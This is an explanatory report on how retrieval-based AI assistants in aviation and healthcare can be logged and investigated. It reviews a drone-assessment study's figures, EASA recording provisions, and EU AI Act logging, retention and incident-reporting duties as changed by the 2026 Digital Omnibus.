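| Synonyms | 75% | 100% | 25% |
| Reworked | 75% | 75% | 50% |

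The paper says that the test used five passages, but no whole number of passages is 75% of five. The figures fit four. The paper also gives a mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right passage. For the synonym questions it is 0.80, which is exactly what four questions would give if the search ranked the right passage first three times and fifth once:

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{5}}{4} = 0.80$$

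On this reading, the search missed the right passage entirely for one of four reworded questions. That result is compatible with a true miss rate of about 1% to 81%, so the test shows that rewording a question can make the search fail, but not how often.

Finding the right passage also did not guarantee a fully supported answer. When queries used the regulation's own terms, the search always ranked the right passage first, but only half of the answers were fully supported and only half used that passage. Across all three wordings, this would mean that five of the 12 answers were fully supported and two contained unsupported statements. The paper's categories do not account for the other five. When the search did badly, answers tended to sound plausible but leave out conditions, exceptions or thresholds. In a drone assessment, an omitted exception may decide whether the flight can go ahead.

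For the classification task, the researchers ran each of five planned operations ten times and took the most common answer.

| Classification | Consistency of the category | Similarity of the explanations | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory pathway | 83.3% | 59.3% | 66.6% |
| Initial ground risk | 86.7% | 43.9% | 80.3% |
| Initial air risk | 96.7% | 60.2% | 80.3% |
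| Depth of assessment | 100.0% | 66.9% | 100.0% |

These figures need the same caution, because accuracy over five operations could only be a multiple of 20%, so 66.6% and 80.3% cannot be right as described. The broad pattern is still believable. The category varied least where the answer was clear and most for the regulatory pathway, which depends on fine points of interpretation. The explanations varied far more than the categories. An assessor who ran the same case twice might get the same ground risk with two quite different justifications, which is another reason not to treat the justification as a record of how the model decided.

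Immordino and colleagues recommend treating the search as the main safety barrier. Operators should monitor how often it misses relevant passages and log which passages the model received. When the evidence is insufficient, the assistant should say so rather than guess. Software should check that the four classifications are consistent, because the model produces each one separately. They also recommend running the model several times and taking a vote.

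A vote helps only if the model is usually right. If it picks the wrong pathway in 70% of runs, a wrong answer will win an outright majority of ten runs about 85% of the time, and the result will look more settled than any single run. The log should therefore keep all ten answers, not just the winner, so that an assessor who sees a six-to-four split knows to read the regulation closely.

For later versions, the researchers propose a program that checks each sentence against the retrieved passages and flags those without support. This would address the unsupported statements but would not catch a missing exception, because an answer can omit an exception and still have support for every sentence. An operator could look for omissions by having ordinary software list every condition in the cited article next to the answer.

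### Whether inputs and outputs are enough to prevent a recurrence

EASA points out that official safety investigations aim to prevent future accidents, not to decide who was responsible. A complete record of inputs and outputs would do much to establish who relied on what. Prevention is harder, because investigators have to recommend a change that will work in situations that have not happened yet.

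EASA's paper lists safety investigators among the people who want a very detailed view of a system's inner workings, partly to establish what caused an output. But its recording provisions cover only inputs, outputs and interactions. The explanation methods it gives as examples, such as maps of the parts of a picture that most affected the result, apply mainly to image recognition, and EASA says these methods will change as research progresses.

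The European Cockpit Association takes a stricter view and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A full log would let investigators track a retrieval-based assistant's inputs and decisions but not understand its processing, so the assistant would not meet the association's standard.

Aviation already learns from accidents without a complete explanation of every decision. Investigators cannot recover the thought process of a pilot who died, but they still recommend better checklists, training and cockpit design. A language model is easier to investigate in one respect, because investigators can give it the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, provided that someone has kept the model, the index and the software. EASA's recording provisions do not require anyone to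 keep these. They cover the data and the tools for reading it, while configuration control, which would preserve the versions, appears elsewhere in the agency's framework. An airline might be unable to preserve a hosted model at all.

How much the record can help prevent another accident depends on where the fault was. In the hypothetical fuel leak, the warning ranked eleventh in the search results and never reached the model. Investigators could recommend that the search always return the leak warning with the balancing procedure, then rerun the search to confirm that it does. They could do this without knowing anything about the model's hidden computation.

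If the warning was instead in the prompt and the model left it out, investigators might rerun the preserved system 200 times and find that it omits the warning in 12 runs, or 6%. They could then reword the instructions, but 50 runs without an omission would be weak evidence of an improvement, as they were for the hospital's edition filter.

Even 1,000 clean runs would test only this warning in this situation. The model might still omit a warning about icing or engine fire, and investigators who didn't understand the cause could not say which warnings were at risk. A better recommendation would be to have ordinary software display every warning attached to a retrieved procedure, word for word, whatever the model writes. Developers could trace that software to a requirement and test it under DO-178C, and it would protect against the omission of any attached warning.

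This remedy works because a warning is fixed text that software can copy. It would not help if the model weighed fuel, weather and runway length badly and recommended the wrong airport, because making that judgement is the assistant's purpose. Software could reject some bad choices, such as a runway that is too short, but investigators would have no firm basis for saying that the model's judgement was safe in other emergencies. They might reasonably recommend withdrawing the function or limiting it to listing the airports and their details.

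The routine logs EASA wants for monitoring may be more useful here than the accident record. An assistant used across a fleet might give 20,000 answers a year, 40 of them about a fuel imbalance. Investigators could read all 40 to see whether it had omitted the leak warning before, on flights where there was no leak and nobody noticed the omission. An accident recorder holds only the flight that went wrong, so an airline that kept no other logs could learn how common the fault was only from further accidents.

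## The logging duties of the EU AI Act

An airline can search its routine logs for earlier omissions only if the assistant has been keeping those logs. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires automatic logging in systems that it classifies as high-risk. This requirement will apply to many clinical assistants from August 2028. The Act affects aircraft only indirectly, and it probably does not cover the hypothetical torque assistant.

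### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must make its operation traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the text, which sets three purposes for the logs:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
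- helping the provider to monitor the product after it goes on sale
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use

The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. For a clinical assistant, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer is usually a hospital.

Article 12 prescribes the log's contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. These systems must record when each use started and ended, the reference database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The reference database is the closest counterpart to an assistant's search index. For other systems, the Act does not specify whether the log must contain retrieved passages, prompts or written reasoning.

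The three purposes support logging more than questions, answers and errors, although a developer could argue that these are enough. If an assistant recommends a dose from a withdrawn guideline, that may present a risk, and nobody could identify it from the question and answer alone. Passage identifiers and an index version would reveal it, provided that someone kept the old index. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, similarly links the first purpose to unique identifiers for training and reference data. The case for requiring written reasoning is weaker, because that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer and customers of hosted models often cannot obtain it.

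According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same rule for deployers. Six months seems too short for treatment advice, because a pattern of harm can take longer to notice. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator in the eighth year might learn how the company built the assistant but not what it advised in a particular case.

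### Interpretation, oversight and incident reports

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, according to RGPD's *Article 13*. The provider must also supply instructions for use that explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. These duties do not clearly require the provider to explain the model's hidden computation, since a doctor can often interpret a recommended dose from the guideline passage.

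Article 14 requires a design that allows people to oversee the system, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can satisfy part of the recording duty and still be inadequate evidence of oversight. For example, an entry that reads "accepted" does not show whether the doctor had any means of checking the advice.

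Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse information about the system's performance after sale. The provider of the blood thinner assistant might count how often the search returns a withdrawn guideline, but it would need data from the hospital to find out whether doctors followed the resulting advice.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the duty is narrower for medical devices. The relevant paragraph, given in myctrl.tools' *Article 73.10*, limits AI Act reports about devices to breaches of fundamental-rights law. If the assistant recommended too much of a blood thinner and the patient bled, the company would report it under device law instead. The company might have to file an AI Act report if the assistant gave consistently worse advice for patients of one ethnic group.

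Where Article 73 applies, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, deployers should also tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours.

### Which assistants are high-risk

A clinical assistant usually becomes high-risk through medical-device law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. EU device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Unlike US law, it has no exemption for advice whose basis a clinician can review. The blood thinner assistant would therefore probably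 be high-risk, while a tool that only finds guidelines by keyword probably would not count as a medical device. Annex III, a separate list of high-risk uses, also includes emergency triage systems.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and most of the duties that follow from that classification, including those in Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26.

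| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 and 73 began to apply, as originally planned |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws already give equivalent protection |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for products under Annex I, including medical devices |
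| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Articles 72 and 73 appear to have had little practical effect so far, because they cover high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not yet apply.

A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. A company that first sells an assistant in July 2028 could therefore avoid the logging duty for a while. The exemption may not last long for an assistant built on a hosted model, because replacing a retired model could count as a significant change.

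The Omnibus kept medical devices in Section A of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, and moved machinery to Section B, where most of them do not. It also allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products whose own laws give at least equivalent protection. The Commission could therefore narrow Articles 12 and 19 for medical devices, but not Article 26. A hospital might then have to keep any logs its assistant generated, even though the Act no longer required the assistant to generate them.

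The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make a larger change by revising medical device law and amending Annex I of the AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, written before the Omnibus became law, the proposal would make device law the main framework for AI in medical devices. If devices moved to Section B of the annex, as machinery did, Article 12 would no longer apply to them directly.

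### Why aviation is different

Under Article 108, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. The Omnibus extended this duty to seven more articles of the EU's aviation regulation, including those on air operations. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the extension as a narrow, technical change that leaves aviation's own certification and enforcement in place.

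The relevant requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Article 12 but not the retention periods in Articles 19 and 26 or the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73. How long an airline must keep an assistant's logs therefore depends on aviation rules, including those that EASA is developing from its recording objectives. For machinery, by contrast, the Omnibus explicitly requires new rules to reflect Articles 19, 72 and 73.

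Article 108 covers only safety components. The Omnibus excludes software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or efficiency, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A developer could not avoid the rules by calling a cockpit assistant a convenience if its advice could endanger a flight. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, similarly notes that a product's AI can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, as well as because of its stated purpose.

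The torque assistant probably falls outside both routes. It is not a component of the aircraft, and Annex III does not list aircraft maintenance, so the repair station would have to decide for itself what to log.

### The draft logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to specify how engineers can implement Article 12. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has formally recognised for the Act, authorities presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers.

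One draft is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* says it describes common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use with a risk management system. Smith (2026) reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage (*Two standards, one architecture*). iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version. That would leave less than six months before the Annex III duties start and about 14 months before those for devices.

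The other, prEN 18229-1, is a European draft written for the Act, and it refers to ISO/IEC 24970. It originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, as an earlier entry from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, shows. The May 2026 version, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. According to ISS, a separate project for transparency and oversight, prEN 18229-3, began in March 2026, so the logging standard is further along.

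The logging draft has sections on choosing events, storing and protecting logs, and privacy. It groups events by the purposes in Article 12, such as signs of a hazard or of a substantial modification. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, for example in its data or performance, from changes in its users or environment. Adding a guideline to an assistant's index seems to be a change inside the system.

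The draft standard applies to every sector and requires providers to work out which events matter for their own product. Its published contents list has sections on the reference database and input data for biometric systems, but no heading for retrieval or prompts. Even the final standard may leave developers of RAG assistants to justify their own list of events. The draft was still out for comment in mid-2026 and could change.

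### A hospital assistant built on another company's model

Suppose a developer first sells the blood thinner assistant in October 2028. The developer runs the search on its own servers and sends each prompt to a hosted model from another company. On 5 March 2029, a hospital doctor asks for the maximum dose for a patient with poor kidney function. The assistant gives a dose that is too high, and the doctor follows it. In October 2029, the hospital notices a cluster of serious bleeds.

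| Record | Who holds it | Who must keep it under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription and the patient's later course | Hospital | Nobody, because it is not a log from the assistant |
| Question, answer and the doctor's click | Developer; also the hospital if it receives a copy | Each of them, for any logs it controls |
| Passages, full prompt, index and template versions | Developer | Developer, if the assistant logs them automatically |
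| Exact model that ran, safety filters applied, full written reasoning | Model company | Nobody, unless the developer has negotiated it |

If the developer kept its logs for only six months, the record of 5 March could have disappeared by 5 September. If the hospital had no copy under its control, it would then have nothing to examine, but it might not have broken any rule. The developer might have broken one, because the Act requires it to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months.

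If the logs survive, the model company's records may not matter. The prompt might show that the search returned only the withdrawn guideline. The developer could then correct the index and look for other affected answers. The hospital would want the old guideline removed at once, but someone should copy the index first so that investigators can rerun the search.

The case is harder if the prompt contained both editions and the model used the old one. Investigators would want to rerun the prompt on the same model, but the developer's log contains only the model identifier that the other company returned. Suzuki found that a hosted model's answers could change between days under the same identifier, so a different answer in October would prove little without verifiable evidence of which version ran. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) observes that the Act points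 towards a need for such evidence, called model-version attestation, but does not define it.

Article 19 does not cover the missing records, because it applies to providers of high-risk systems and the model company supplies only a component. The relevant rule is Article 25(4), under which the developer and the model company must have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the developer needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, but the article does not mention logs. The developer could ask for:

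- a shared request number, so that investigators can match entries in both logs
- a signed record of the exact model version with each answer
- the same retention period as its own
- notice before the model changes
- access to the full written reasoning after a serious incident

A small developer may lack the bargaining power to get all of these. It could instead run an open model on its own hardware and hold the records itself, although it would also have to maintain the model.

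The division gets worse when an assistant consists of several agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that no single log in such a system records the whole decision, because the evidence is spread across the agents. In the hospital example, the evidence for one assistant is similarly spread across three organisations.

### Cost, privacy and vagueness

Industry's complaint about cost has already influenced the law. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council accepted that the compliance burden was heavier than expected and that keeping the original date could significantly increase costs. They blamed delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities rather than logging itself.

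Storage is unlikely to be a major expense. If a hospital asked 1,000 questions a day and each record took up 20 kilobytes, a year of logs would come to about 7 gigabytes. It costs more to decide which events matter, control who can read the logs and negotiate with suppliers. The delay gives companies more time for this work, but they still have to do it. The limits on duplicate reports and requirements should spare them some of it if device law covers the same risks.

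Privacy is a stronger objection, because those 1,000 daily questions could describe patients and show what each doctor did not know. The Act makes its six-month minimum subject to data protection law, which can justify earlier deletion. It also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Neither rule specifies how much patient detail a log needs to be useful. Deleting the questions before the rest of the log would protect patients, but the hospital could no longer rerun the exact prompts.

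Other critics think the duties demand too little, or are too vague to enforce. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The Penda research, in which many officers followed alerts only partly, supports this concern. But Article 12 probably does not already require such detail, because it concerns events that the system can record automatically. Articles 14 and 26 are a better basis for asking how the hospital organised its review. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* separately criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious enough to report.

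Broad wording is reasonable for the Act as a whole, because one law has to cover very different products and a fixed list would soon be out of date. It is less reasonable for retrieval-based assistants, which nearly all have an index, a set of passages and a prompt. The Commission could name these items in guidance without changing the law. Until it does, a hospital can test a product before buying it by asking the developer to reconstruct one answer from the previous month, including the passages the model received and the edition each came from.
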